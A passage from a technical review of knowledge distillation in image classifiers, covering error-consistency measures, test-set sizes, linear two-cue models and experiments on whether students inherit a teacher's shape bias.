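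Kappa can also be 1 when two networks have different shape biases. Suppose both give shape answers on the same 300 of 1,000 images. On the other 700, the first always answers by texture, while the second answers by texture on 100 and gives unrelated answers on 600. Their shape biases are 0.30 and 0.75, but their kappa is 1 because texture answers and unrelated answers both count as errors.

A network's shape bias can rise without its errors becoming more like people's. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) measured the kappa between several networks and people, averaged over 17 sets of unusual images. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21% and a kappa of 0.21. Training it with added noise raised its shape bias to 57% but its kappa only to 0.24. Adding noise at test time as well raised shape bias to 78% but lowered kappa to 0.18. Accuracy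 also fell, from 0.57 to 0.43, which may explain part of the drop in kappa.

For cue-conflict images, it is therefore useful to also compare the networks in a way that doesn't require a correct answer. Researchers can calculate how often the two networks choose the same one of the 16 categories, or apply ordinary Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves. Either measure would distinguish a student that gives the teacher's texture answer from one that gives an unrelated answer.

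### How alike unrelated networks are

Networks trained separately make many of the same errors, so an error shared by a teacher and its student is not necessarily evidence that the student inherited it. *Beyond accuracy* compared 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet and found them more consistent with one another than people are on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections designed to resemble the visual system of primates, had a kappa of 0.71 with an ordinary ResNet-50. The highest value for any pair was 0.79, between a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, which come from different families of CNN and have 18 and 121 layers.

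Training without labels makes little difference to which errors a network makes. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 supervised CNNs with eight that had learned their features from unlabelled images. Errors were as consistent between the two groups as within each group. The eight did not avoid labels entirely, since each still needed a final layer to turn its features into classes.

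*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* extended the comparison to 52 models, including vision transformers and adversarially trained networks. On sketches, most of them formed one large cluster with similar errors. The study also gives kappa between a standard ResNet-50 and four other networks on five kinds of image:

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Repainted photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
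|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, limited to 9 by 9 pixel windows | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

None of these networks had learned from another, so the values are a rough guide to how high kappa can be without distillation. For a VGG-16 teacher and a ResNet-50 student, the baseline would be about 0.6 on cue-conflict images. With a teacher trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the baseline on those images is only 0.27, which leaves more room to detect inheritance, but on silhouettes it is 0.67. A kappa of 0.7 between that teacher and its student would therefore be strong evidence of inheritance on cue-conflict images but weak evidence on silhouettes.

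The study's explanation is that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, the easy cues that happen to predict the labels. This would account for the low values in the last row, where the architecture is the same and only the training images differ. It would also explain why the ViT, which can learn many kinds of cue, usually makes errors more like the ResNet-50's than the heavily restricted BagNet-9 does. The cue-conflict values, 0.48 and 0.44, fit this second prediction less well. Differences in accuracy may also matter, because the network trained on repainted photographs is presumably much more accurate on them than the standard one, and that alone would lower kappa.

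A few models fall outside the main cluster. On sketches, some models trained on hundreds of millions of images made errors closer to those of people. Jaini and colleagues found a similar division on cue-conflict images when they turned image generators into classifiers. One method adds noise to the picture, has the generator reconstruct it once for each possible class, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. The classifiers they built from three generators had shape biases of 92% to 99%, and their errors resembled people's more than other networks' errors did. Some of that resemblance reflects the classifiers' preference for shape.

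Error consistency between networks is not always high. The study of decision variable correlation, which compared networks with monkey brains, found an average kappa of only 0.23 between networks, about the same as between monkeys (0.22). The researchers fitted a linear classifier to each network's features instead of using the network's own answers, and used a different set of images. Published values therefore cannot replace testing an independent student on the same images and scoring its answers in the same way.

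Researchers could make the comparison more informative by training two teachers on the same stylised images from different random starting points, then distilling a student from only one. If the student's kappa rises equally with both teachers, the student has probably learned something that all teachers trained this way share, such as a preference for shape. A larger rise with its own teacher would indicate that the student had also learned that teacher's particular mistakes.

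### How many images a comparison needs

Papers have often reported kappa without a measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw images at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as the original set, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the values as a confidence interval. With 400 images, the interval is about 0.2 wide even under good conditions. It is widest when the true kappa is near 0.5, and it also grows when the networks are almost always right or almost always wrong.

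Many published differences are too small for the data to establish. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 52 models from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, ranked by their consistency with people. Each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The reanalysis still supported the main finding that people were clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks.

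They recommend at least 1,000 images, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. A teacher-student study needs somewhat more images because it has to estimate the difference between the teacher's kappa with the distilled student and its kappa with the independent student. A student's kappa above zero would prove little, because unrelated networks reach 0.6.

The following rough figures assume accuracies of 75% and kappas near 0.5. The last column gives the difference between the two students that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

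| Images | 95% interval for one kappa | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | ± 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 400 | ± 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,200 | ± 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 50,000 | ± 0.01 | 0.02 |

The calculation treats the two kappas as independent estimates. Both students are compared with the same teacher on the same images, so a difference between the kappas is usually somewhat easier to detect than the calculation implies. Researchers can account for this by resampling images, keeping all three networks' answers to each image together, and recalculating the difference each time.

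A set of 160 line drawings or silhouettes is therefore too small to detect anything but a very large effect, and the 1,200 cue-conflict images are enough to detect a difference of about 0.1. The 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs are much better. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 76% of them correctly, which is very close to the accuracy Klein and colleagues recommend, and testing a network on all of them takes little compute. Small test sets are common in this field because people could never classify so many images, but this limit doesn't apply when comparing networks with each other.

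With 50,000 test images, the number of students limits the comparison more than the number of images does. Bootstrapping the images shows how much kappa would vary with other images of the same kind, but not how much it would vary if the researchers retrained the student from a different random start. A kappa difference of 0.03 between one distilled and one independent student could be highly significant and still disappear with another pair, so both kinds of student need several training runs.

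## What a teacher's outputs reveal about the cues it uses

In most distillation experiments, the student sees only ordinary photographs. Shape and texture indicate the same class in these images, so a teacher that relies on shape will usually give the same answer as one that relies on texture. The student can learn the teacher's preference only if it affects the teacher's probabilities.

### A teacher with two cues

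Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from elephants and reduces every picture to two numbers. The first, s, is the evidence from shape, and the second, t, is the evidence from texture. Positive values indicate a cat and negative values an elephant. The teacher's logit is

z = 3s + t

and its probability for "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so shape counts three times as much as texture. The student's logit is as + bt, and it has to find the weights a and b by imitating the teacher.

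If shape and texture agree on every transfer image (s = t), the teacher's logit is 4s and the student's is (a + b)s, so any student whose weights sum to 4 matches the teacher on all of these images. One such student has a = 1 and b = 3. On an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant (s = 1, t = −1), the teacher's logit is 2 and this student's is −2, so they give opposite answers with equal confidence. More transfer images of the same kind or a larger distillation weight would not help, because the distillation loss is already zero.

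Now suppose that the cues differ in strength. One photograph shows a cat in clear outline with slightly blurred fur (1, 0.5). Another is a close-up with sharp fur and part of the outline cut off (0.5, 1). The teacher's logits are 3.5 and 2.5, so a perfect imitator must satisfy two equations:

a + 0.5b = 3.5
0.5a + b = 2.5

The only solution is a = 3 and b = 1. Neither photograph contains a conflict between cues, but together they determine the student's output on an image that does.

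| Image (s, t) | Teacher's probability for "cat" | Student with weights 1 and 3 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 98.2% | 98.2% | Cat |
| (1, 0.5) | 97.1% | 92.4% | Cat |
| (0.5, 1) | 92.4% | 97.1% | Cat |
| (1, −1) | 88.1% | 11.9% | None |

Hard labels do not determine the weights, because both photographs are labelled "cat" and the texture-preferring student gets both right. Soft labels do determine them, but the teacher and that student differ by less than five percentage points on these two photographs, so a student that imitates its teacher only roughly could easily fail to reproduce the difference.

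### Recovering the teacher's weights

Ojha and colleagues make the same argument for a linear classifier with any number of inputs. Let each image x have m inputs, and let the teacher's logit be Wₜ·x + bₜ. An independent student only has to put every image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which is a set of inequalities with many solutions. A distilled student has to match the logit itself:

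Wₛ·x + bₛ = Wₜ·x + bₜ for every transfer image x

These are linear equations in m + 1 unknowns, the m weights and the bias. They have exactly one solution if there are m + 1 images that are linearly independent once a constant 1 is appended to each for the bias. The teacher's weights and bias satisfy the equations, so the student must end up with the same values. Geometrically, each soft label fixes an image's distance from the teacher's boundary, and only one boundary is the right distance from all the images.

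The condition on the number of images is easy to meet, since ImageNet has over a million training photographs and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. The other conditions are stricter. Both classifiers must be linear and use the same inputs, the student must match the logits exactly, and the images must vary independently in every input. If s = t in every image, even a million images give only one equation for the two cue weights.

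*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) shows which of the many perfect imitators training produces when the student is linear, starts with all its weights at zero and trains until it converges. If there are at least as many training images as input dimensions, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. This theorem assumes that the inputs have a probability density, which rules out an exact dependence such as s = t. With fewer images, the student learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of its training images, because gradient descent only moves its weights within that span.

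By the same reasoning, the student in the s = t example ends with a weight of 2 on both shape and texture, so its logit for the cat with elephant skin is 0. If texture instead reaches the student three times as strongly as shape, so that its inputs are s and 3t, the same rule gives a logit of 0.4s + 3.6t. This student still imitates the teacher perfectly on the transfer images, but it classifies the hybrid as an elephant with 96% probability. It relies on texture because texture is the stronger input, even though nothing in the loss favours it.

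Real photographs presumably lie between exact agreement and full independence, in which case the length of training matters. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) analyses linear regression trained by gradient descent. By time τ, the fit along each direction of the data has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−λτ) of its final value, where λ is larger for directions in which the data vary more.

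The teacher's logit, 3s + t, equals 2(s + t) + (s − t), and its preference for shape comes entirely from the second term. If the two cues nearly always agree, s − t varies very little. Say λ is 1 for the sum and 0.01 for the difference. At τ = 5, the student has learned 99% of the first term and 5% of the second, so its logit is about 2.04s + 1.94t. The student matches the teacher closely on ordinary photographs but has almost no preference for shape. It would have to train about 60 times as long to learn 95% of the second term.

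Nagarajan and colleagues prove that distillation makes this tendency stronger. A teacher trained by gradient descent has already underlearned the weak directions, and its student learns them even less. They observed the same pattern in a small neural network trained on handwritten digits. Across many image datasets, students were even less confident than their teachers on images where the teacher's confidence was low. This happened even when the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation. However, the theorem is about directions in the input data, and it does not establish whether the difference between shape and texture is a weak direction in photographs.

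*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares students with controls that share their starting weights. It reports that higher temperatures significantly reduced how much of the teacher's behaviour passed to the student, although raising the temperature might seem to give small differences between soft labels more influence.

### Colours the student never saw

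Neural networks are not linear, so Ojha and colleagues tested whether a student still recovers its teacher's decision boundary. They trained a small CNN as the teacher to recognise handwritten digits from three datasets: the original grey digits, the same digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto patches of natural photographs. They trained students with the same architecture on only the grey digits.

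To compare two networks, the researchers picked three images from a dataset and took the plane that passes through them. Each point on the plane is a blend of the three images. Both networks classified points across the plane. The score was the overlap between the regions they assigned to each class, averaged over 50 planes, where 1 means the regions were identical.

| Similarity to the teacher | Independent student | Output distillation | Feature distillation | Contrastive distillation |
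|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

On coloured backgrounds, output distillation closed 44% of the gap to the teacher's similarity to itself, which is 1, and feature distillation closed 65%. On the grey digits there was hardly any gap to close. A test on data like the students' training data would therefore have missed almost everything that distillation changed.

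Ojha and colleagues connect this result to the linear argument, but that argument cannot fully explain it. Grey digits do not vary in colour, so a linear student would learn nothing from them about how its teacher weighs one colour against another. More convincingly, they also suggest that the teacher had learned features that work on any background, such as stroke shape, and that its responses to grey digits led the student to similar features. Some of the rise in similarity may also come from the distilled students' higher accuracy on the coloured digits. Repeating the experiment with a teacher trained only on grey digits would show how much of the effect depends on experience with colour.

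The effect also appears with photographs. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on four collections of photographs with the same five categories, then distilled students on three of the collections. On the fourth, Caltech-101, the independent student was 54.3% accurate and the student trained by output distillation was 71.8% accurate. On the three collections that both students had seen, their accuracies differed by little more than one percentage point.

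A student can even learn from pictures that show no objects. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, Frank and Davis (2024) trained ResNet-50 teachers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and distilled them into ResNet-18 students using various sets of transfer data. When they replaced the original images, they used at most 50,000 substitutes.

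| Transfer images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training images | 96.0% | 67.1% |
| Abstract patterns from graphics programs | 94.0% | 56.9% |
| Plain coloured circles, squares and triangles | 92.1% | 28.0% |
| Random noise | 69.2% | 5.4% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4% | 11.3% |

The aircraft photographs are the most realistic of the substitutes but gave the worst result on CIFAR-10. The teacher put nearly all of them into very few classes, so its outputs gave the student little information about the boundaries between the other classes. When Frank and Davis added small perturbations that pushed the photographs across those boundaries, the student's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. They conclude that distillation depends on sampling the teacher's responses widely enough, and that realistic images mainly make the sampling more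 efficient.

Frank and Davis also replaced the soft labels with the teacher's top answer alone. On CIFAR-10's own images, accuracy barely changed (96.1% against 96.0%), but on the abstract patterns it fell from 94.0% to 91.7%. This fits the two-cue example, where soft labels matter most when many solutions fit the hard labels.

These experiments measured accuracy, not cue preference. The plain shapes have no surface texture, so they show little about how much a teacher relies on texture. The two-cue example implies that a researcher who wants a student to inherit a preference for shape should choose transfer images in which shape and texture vary separately, even if the images look strange.

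### The pull of the simplest cue

When any of several cues would give a low training loss, networks tend to use the simplest. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this tendency, called simplicity bias, precise. They measure a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that cue alone. A cue that needs one piece is simpler than a cue that needs four.

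In one test, every image had a handwritten digit in one half and a small photograph in the other. Zeros came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the class. The trained networks used only the digits. Swapping the digits at random reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but swapping the photographs did not change it. In simpler artificial data, networks relied on the simplest cue even when it predicted the label less accurately than the other cues.

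The bias may be less absolute than this suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-photograph task, isolates the highest-ranked features the networks learned, and finds that they do generally respond to the photographs. A network can apparently learn the harder cue even when that cue doesn't determine its output.

If texture is the easier cue for a CNN, simplicity bias would push a student towards it whatever its teacher uses. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, studied this problem directly. They first needed a definition of using a cue. They treat an image as the product of underlying variables z, such as an object's shape and its background, which a process g turns into pixels. A network f uses the set of variables I on that image if

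f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the variables in I

If a network uses only a certain set of cues, changing everything else in the image does not change its output. Two networks use the same mechanism if their outputs stay the same under the same changes. A cue-conflict image makes one such change by replacing the texture and keeping the shape.

The definition is stricter than a shape bias score when it is applied to the full output. In the two-cue example, switching the texture from 1 to −1 while the shape stays at 1 lowers the teacher's logit from 4 to 2. The answer is still "cat", so the teacher would have a shape bias of 100% on such images even though its output also depends on texture.

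Wu and colleagues then built images with up to three cues: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a Fashion-MNIST picture of a garment with the same class number joined to it, and a box of random pixels whose position in the photograph indicated the class. They made one dataset for each of the seven possible combinations of cues. They trained a ResNet-18 teacher on each dataset, then distilled each teacher into another ResNet-18 on each of the seven datasets, without true labels. They ran all 49 pairings of teacher and distillation dataset with three random seeds and tested every student on all seven kinds of image.

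When both the teacher's and the student's data contained the box, students trained by output distillation learned to classify by the box with nearly 100% accuracy and ignored the photograph and the garment. This is weaker evidence against inheritance than it first appears, because the teachers had also come to rely on the box, and the students arguably inherited that preference.

When the box was in both datasets but the garments were only in the student's, the student could learn to classify by garment. The teacher used the box to produce correct soft labels, and the garments also predicted those labels. Similarly, a shape-biased teacher could label ordinary photographs correctly by outline while its student learned to predict those labels from fur.

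Wu and colleagues tried two ways of giving the student more information. One of them, Jacobian matching, penalizes differences between the two networks' gradients, which describe how each output would respond to a small change in each pixel. In the two-cue example, the gradient of the teacher's logit is 3 for shape and 1 for texture on every image, so matching it on a single image would determine both weights, even if s = t.

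The effect in the experiments was subtle. Students learned less from cues that only their own data contained. Their outputs moved closer to the teacher's when both networks had trained on the same kind of data, but further away when the datasets differed. One possible reason for the weak effect is that the penalty, as Wu and colleagues write it, compares gradients of the probabilities, and these gradients are close to zero wherever the teacher is confident.

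Contrastive distillation had a stronger effect. It brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's, and the student learned much less about the box when only one of the two datasets contained it, but could still learn it when both did. The method also trained slowly, with an accuracy penalty of around 40%, and a student that has learned less overall will also have learned less about the box. Wu and colleagues expect longer training to remove the penalty, and they warn against generalising from these datasets. In the digit experiment by Ojha and colleagues, contrastive distillation barely moved the student's boundary towards the teacher's.

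### How often the cues have to come apart

In their linear argument, Ojha and colleagues assume that the transfer images vary in enough independent ways for only one student to match all the teacher's outputs. But in the three-cue images used in these experiments, every cue that is present indicates the class on every image, so students that use different cues can all match the teacher.

Wu and colleagues tested cases between these extremes, using strings of bits instead of images. The correct answer depended on whether certain bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and an easier version of the same puzzle appeared elsewhere in the string. The teacher had learned only the hard puzzle. The researchers varied the fraction of transfer examples in which the two puzzles had the same answer.

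The student learned the hard puzzle at every fraction except 100%, though it took longer as the exceptions became rarer. Jacobian matching shortened the training but still needed some exceptions. This test is cleaner than the three-cue images because the teacher did not share the student's bias. The result agrees with the two-cue example: a few informative examples can be enough if training lasts long enough.

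In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) trained students to tell land birds from water birds, using real transfer images in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. They had guided the ResNet-50 teacher to look at the bird. When they tested four student architectures on birds with the opposite background, the students trained by output distillation were right on only 20.5% to 27.5% of the images. Guessing would give 50%, so these students mostly went by background.

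The teacher's agreement with the students implies that it classified at most about 65% of these test images correctly. Adding a loss that makes each student's map of important pixels resemble the teacher's raised the students' accuracy to between 32% and 38%. In a further test with a ResNet-18 student, blending pairs of training images and training five times as long also increased agreement with the teacher.

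A second experiment by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues measures how much the outputs reveal about where a teacher looks. They took two teachers with different habits. One concentrated its evidence inside the box drawn around an object, and the other spread its evidence so as to cover more of the box. The table gives two scores for these habits, in percent:

| | Evidence inside the box | Overlap with the box |
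|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 |
| Second teacher | 65.0 | 49.7 |
| Student of the first, outputs only | 60.1 | 31.6 |
| Student of the second, outputs only | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| Independent student | 50.0 | 29.0 |

Both distilled students scored higher than the independent one on both measures, but they differed from each other by only 1.2 and 4.1 points, while their teachers differ by 10.7 and 28.4. Roughly an eighth of the difference between the teachers therefore reached the students through the outputs. Comparing the students only with the independent one would have greatly overstated how much they had learned about their particular teacher. With the additional loss on the maps, the students differed by 10.8 and 20.9 points.

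Even when the training data contains exceptions to a shortcut, distillation does not always pass on a teacher's lower reliance on it. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) describes a similar test on internet traffic, with a planted feature that matched the correct class in 90% of training examples. Setting the feature to a wrong value lowered the teacher's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.103. It lowered the scores of the distilled and independent students by nearly twice as much, between 0.185 and 0.196, with little difference between the two groups. The students had about 101,000 parameters against the teacher's 2.3 million, so they may have been too small to imitate the teacher in this respect.

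*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* reports a similar problem with image and language models trained to avoid misleading cues. Distilled students often relied on those cues more than their teachers did. They did better on familiar data than students trained by the same methods without a teacher, but about the same on unfamiliar data. Transfer worked best when teacher and student were similar in size.

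ImageNet probably contains photographs in which one cue is much stronger than the other, such as silhouettes against the sky and close-ups of fur. To test how far a network can learn a preference for one cue from such images, one could train a teacher on Stylized-ImageNet and then distil it on ordinary photographs.

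## Teachers made shape-biased by their training data

Ojha and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher trained only on Stylized-ImageNet, with a shape bias of 0.81. Their student was a ResNet-18, which has a shape bias of 0.21 when trained on labels alone. The student trained only on unstylised ImageNet photographs, with the true labels and the teacher's responses to the same photographs.

### A stylised teacher and ordinary photographs

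The researchers tried output, feature and contrastive distillation, each with a lower and a higher distillation weight. For every setting they trained two students from different random starting points. The shares of the gap in this table follow from their averages:

| Network | Shape bias | Share of the gap closed | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent student | 0.21 | 0% | 70.04% |
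| Output distillation, lower weight | 0.26 | 8% | 70.65% |
| Output distillation, higher weight | 0.50 | 48% | 61.45% |
| Feature distillation, lower weight | 0.22 | 2% | 70.45% |
| Feature distillation, higher weight | 0.24 | 5% | 68.82% |
| Contrastive distillation, lower weight | 0.24 | 5% | 69.96% |
| Contrastive distillation, higher weight | 0.25 | 7% | 69.56% |
| Teacher | 0.81 | 100% | 60.18% |

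Only output distillation at the higher weight had a large effect. It closed almost half the gap in shape bias, and the two runs gave the same score to two decimal places. At the lower weight, the gain of 0.05 was small but larger than the variation between runs, and the student was slightly more accurate than the independent one. The gains from the other two methods, between 0.01 and 0.04, are close to what chance could produce.

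The student with a shape bias of 0.50 lost 8.6 percentage points of accuracy and finished 1.3 points above its teacher. It closed 87% of the gap in accuracy but 48% of the gap in shape bias, so it acquired more of the teacher's weakness on ordinary photographs than of its preference for shape.

The paper's appendix appears to swap the weights for output distillation. It gives the "lower" setting a distillation weight of 0.9 and a label weight of 0.1, and the "higher" setting the reverse. But a student that learns almost entirely from the teacher should roughly match the teacher's accuracy, and only the "higher" student did. The weights for the other two methods are in the expected order. If the two entries are swapped, the ratio of distillation weight to label weight rises from 1:9 in the "lower" setting to 9:1 in the "higher" setting, an 81-fold increase.

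The contrastive weight rose only from 0.8 to 1.2, with the label weight fixed at 1. That change is too small to show whether a strong contrastive loss would transfer shape bias. The feature distillation weight rose much further, from 0.2 to 100, but the student still closed only 5% of the gap and lost 1.2 points of accuracy.

The choice of layer may explain why feature distillation had so little effect. The student imitated a layer in the middle of the teacher, and its own later layers could still combine those features differently. In the colour experiment, Ojha and colleagues found that imitating deeper layers made the student less sensitive to colour, but they didn't repeat that test for shape.

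It is less certain how much of the rise to 0.50 reflects a real preference for shape. The study reports only the ratio, not the numbers of shape and texture answers. That ratio can rise just because a network loses texture answers faster than shape answers, and this student had become much less accurate. The study also didn't distill a student from an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same high weight. That comparison would show whether strong imitation raises the score regardless of the teacher's shape bias. Students of an ordinarily trained ViT stayed between 0.20 and 0.22, but their output distillation used a low weight.

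Cue-conflict images are made with style transfer, so a teacher trained on stylised images has practised on similar images, while the student has not. If this familiarity inflates the teacher's score of 0.81, the true gap is smaller and the student closed more than 48% of it.

### A teacher trained on event recordings

Kihara and colleagues used a teacher trained on N-ImageNet rather than on stylised images. N-ImageNet was made by displaying ImageNet photographs on a monitor and recording the screen with an event camera. Edges show up reliably in these recordings, but texture shows up less consistently.

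Every recording has a matching photograph, so the teacher received the recording while the student received the photograph. The distillation loss compared their class probabilities at a temperature of 3. Both models were ResNet-34s. The teacher classified only 48.4% of the validation recordings correctly.

The main student had a distillation weight of 0.2, and a second student, with a weight of 1.0, learned from soft labels alone. To find out what the event recordings contributed, the researchers also distilled students from ResNet-34 teachers trained on ordinary photographs, greyscale photographs, pure black-and-white images and edge maps:

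| Teacher's training images | Distillation weight | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on greyscale photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0 | 0.212 | 73.9% | 62.4% | 23.7% |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.2 | 0.214 | 74.7% | 63.0% | 24.4% |
| Greyscale photographs | 0.2 | 0.251 | 74.6% | 69.5% | 25.6% |
| Edge maps | 0.2 | 0.270 | 71.1% | 65.1% | 27.9% |
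| Black-and-white images | 0.2 | 0.284 | 64.8% | 56.2% | 23.5% |
| Event recordings | 0.2 | 0.375 | 69.7% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
| Event recordings | 1.0 | 0.487 | 53.5% | 52.6% | 24.5% |

The student with an ordinary teacher is the most useful control. Its shape bias was almost the same as the independent student's, so soft labels alone do not raise the score, at least at this weight. This makes the stylised-teacher result a little more convincing.

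Loss of colour explains only part of the effect. The greyscale teacher's student and the main event student each lost about 5 points on test photographs without colour, compared with more than 11 for the independent student. But the greyscale teacher produced only about a quarter of the event teacher's rise in shape bias, and the edge-map teacher produced about a third.

Kihara and colleagues do not report the teacher's shape bias, which would require recording the cue-conflict images with an event camera. Without that measurement, the share of the gap between student and teacher that was closed cannot be calculated. The study shows that the student became more shape-biased, and the nature of the recordings suggests that the teacher probably was already.

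### Could a weak teacher produce the same effect?

A teacher that is right less than half the time tends to spread its probability over many classes. Such flat soft labels might change a student's score on the cue-conflict test even if they carried no preference for shape. Kihara and colleagues raise this possibility but argue against it, because the student trained on soft labels alone had the highest shape bias of their distilled students. They reason that this student should have shown the weakest effect if the teacher's uncertainty had merely diluted what it learned.

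This argument doesn't rule out the possibility that flat soft labels themselves raise the score, because the student trained only on them should then also score highest. The black-and-white teacher provides better evidence. Its student lost 9.1 points of accuracy, more than twice as many as the main event student, but gained less than half as much shape bias, so a drop in accuracy is evidently not enough to produce the effect. The cleanest control would be a teacher trained on ordinary photographs and stopped at about 48% accuracy.

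The students' training also differed in several details, including the learning rate, which was 0.002 for the event students and the independent student but 0.00075 for the students of the ordinary, greyscale and black-and-white teachers. Each result also comes from a single run, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 between the controls mean little. Neither the training differences nor the variation between runs is likely to account for the main student's rise of 0.163.

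The student with a weight of 1.0 is harder to interpret. Its loss used plain, centred photographs, whereas the independent student was trained on random crops with further distortions and erased patches. Random crops often cut off part of an object's outline, so training without them might be enough to raise a student's shape bias. The main event student was trained on both versions, the distorted ones with the labels and the plain ones with the soft labels. The ordinary teacher's student was also trained on both, and its shape bias did not rise, so the plain photographs are an unlikely explanation for the score of 0.375.

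For both event students, the researchers randomly flipped the teacher's recordings and shifted them by up to 20 pixels, but gave the student a fixed view of the photograph. They think this mismatch acted as harmless variation, but they did not test it separately.

### Better at shape, or only worse at texture?

The main event student's higher shape bias came with an improvement at recognising objects by shape, which the ratio alone could not show. Although it was less accurate than the independent student on photographs, it recognised more sketches (28.1% against 23.7%). It also did better on black-and-white images (49.0% against 41.4%) and on silhouettes (5.4% against 3.3%), where very little texture remains.

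The student trained on soft labels alone does not fit this pattern. It had a much higher shape bias, but it recognised only 24.5% of the sketches and 34.9% of the black-and-white images, and the independent student recognised more of the black-and-white images. Much of the rise in shape bias from 0.375 to 0.487 may have come from giving fewer texture answers. The same could be true of the stylised teacher's student, which had a shape bias of 0.50, since it also closely followed a fairly inaccurate teacher. Ojha and colleagues do not report that student's accuracy on sketches or silhouettes, so this cannot be checked from their study.

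Recognising shapes is also different from preferring them. The edge-map teacher's student recognised 27.9% of sketches, nearly as many as the main event student, but its shape bias was only 0.270. It had learned to use outlines when nothing else was available, but still mostly relied on texture when shape and texture conflicted.

Kihara and colleagues also tested ordinary photographs with one cue disrupted, the kind of check Burgert and colleagues recommend. They cut each photograph into a grid, shuffled the pieces and compared the independent student with the event student, both trained with a longer, more modern recipe. On a 4 by 4 grid, the independent student kept 71% of its original accuracy and the event student kept 53%. The event student depended more on how the parts of an image fit together, even in pictures without conflicting cues.

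But shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these could harm a network that is sensitive to edges even if it did not use overall form. A network trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images had a shape bias of 0.428, higher than the main event student's, but shuffling harmed it about as much as it harmed the independent student. Networks that acquire a high shape bias in different ways apparently use shape differently.

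With the modern recipe, the event student's advantage on sketches fell from 4.4 points to 2.0, and its disadvantage on photographs grew from 4.2 points to 5.1. The study gives no cue-conflict scores for these two networks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four more CNN architectures, training a new event teacher for each. For VGG-16 and ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent CNN, plots of the cue-conflict answers show a clear shift towards shape. The shuffling test gave the same pattern in all four. The cost in accuracy varied widely, even though the distillation weight was always 0.2:

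| Student architecture | Independent student | Event student | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 81.5% | 78.4% | 3.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 4.2 |
| RepLKNet-31B, with very large filters | 83.5% | 76.6% | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2% | 67.5% | 10.7 |
| VGG-16 | 69.0% | 55.9% | 13.1 |

VGG-16 had the least accurate teacher (42.1%) and ConvNeXt-Base had the most accurate (52.4%), but ResNet-50's teacher (51.1%) was more accurate than ResNet-34's. So the teacher's accuracy can explain only some of the variation.

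### Why shape bias cost accuracy

With both the stylised and the event teacher, the student that imitated most closely had the highest shape bias and the lowest accuracy. Some of the loss follows directly from the loss function. Let the distillation weight be α and the label weight 1 − α. At temperature 1, the output that minimises the loss on a training image is the weighted average of the two targets:

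student's output = (1 − α) × label + α × teacher's output

Suppose that the teacher sees a photograph of a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 20% and "fox" 60%. The best output for the student then depends on the weight:

| Distillation weight | Cat | Fox | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 6% | Cat |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | Cat |
| 0.9 | 28% | 54% | Fox |

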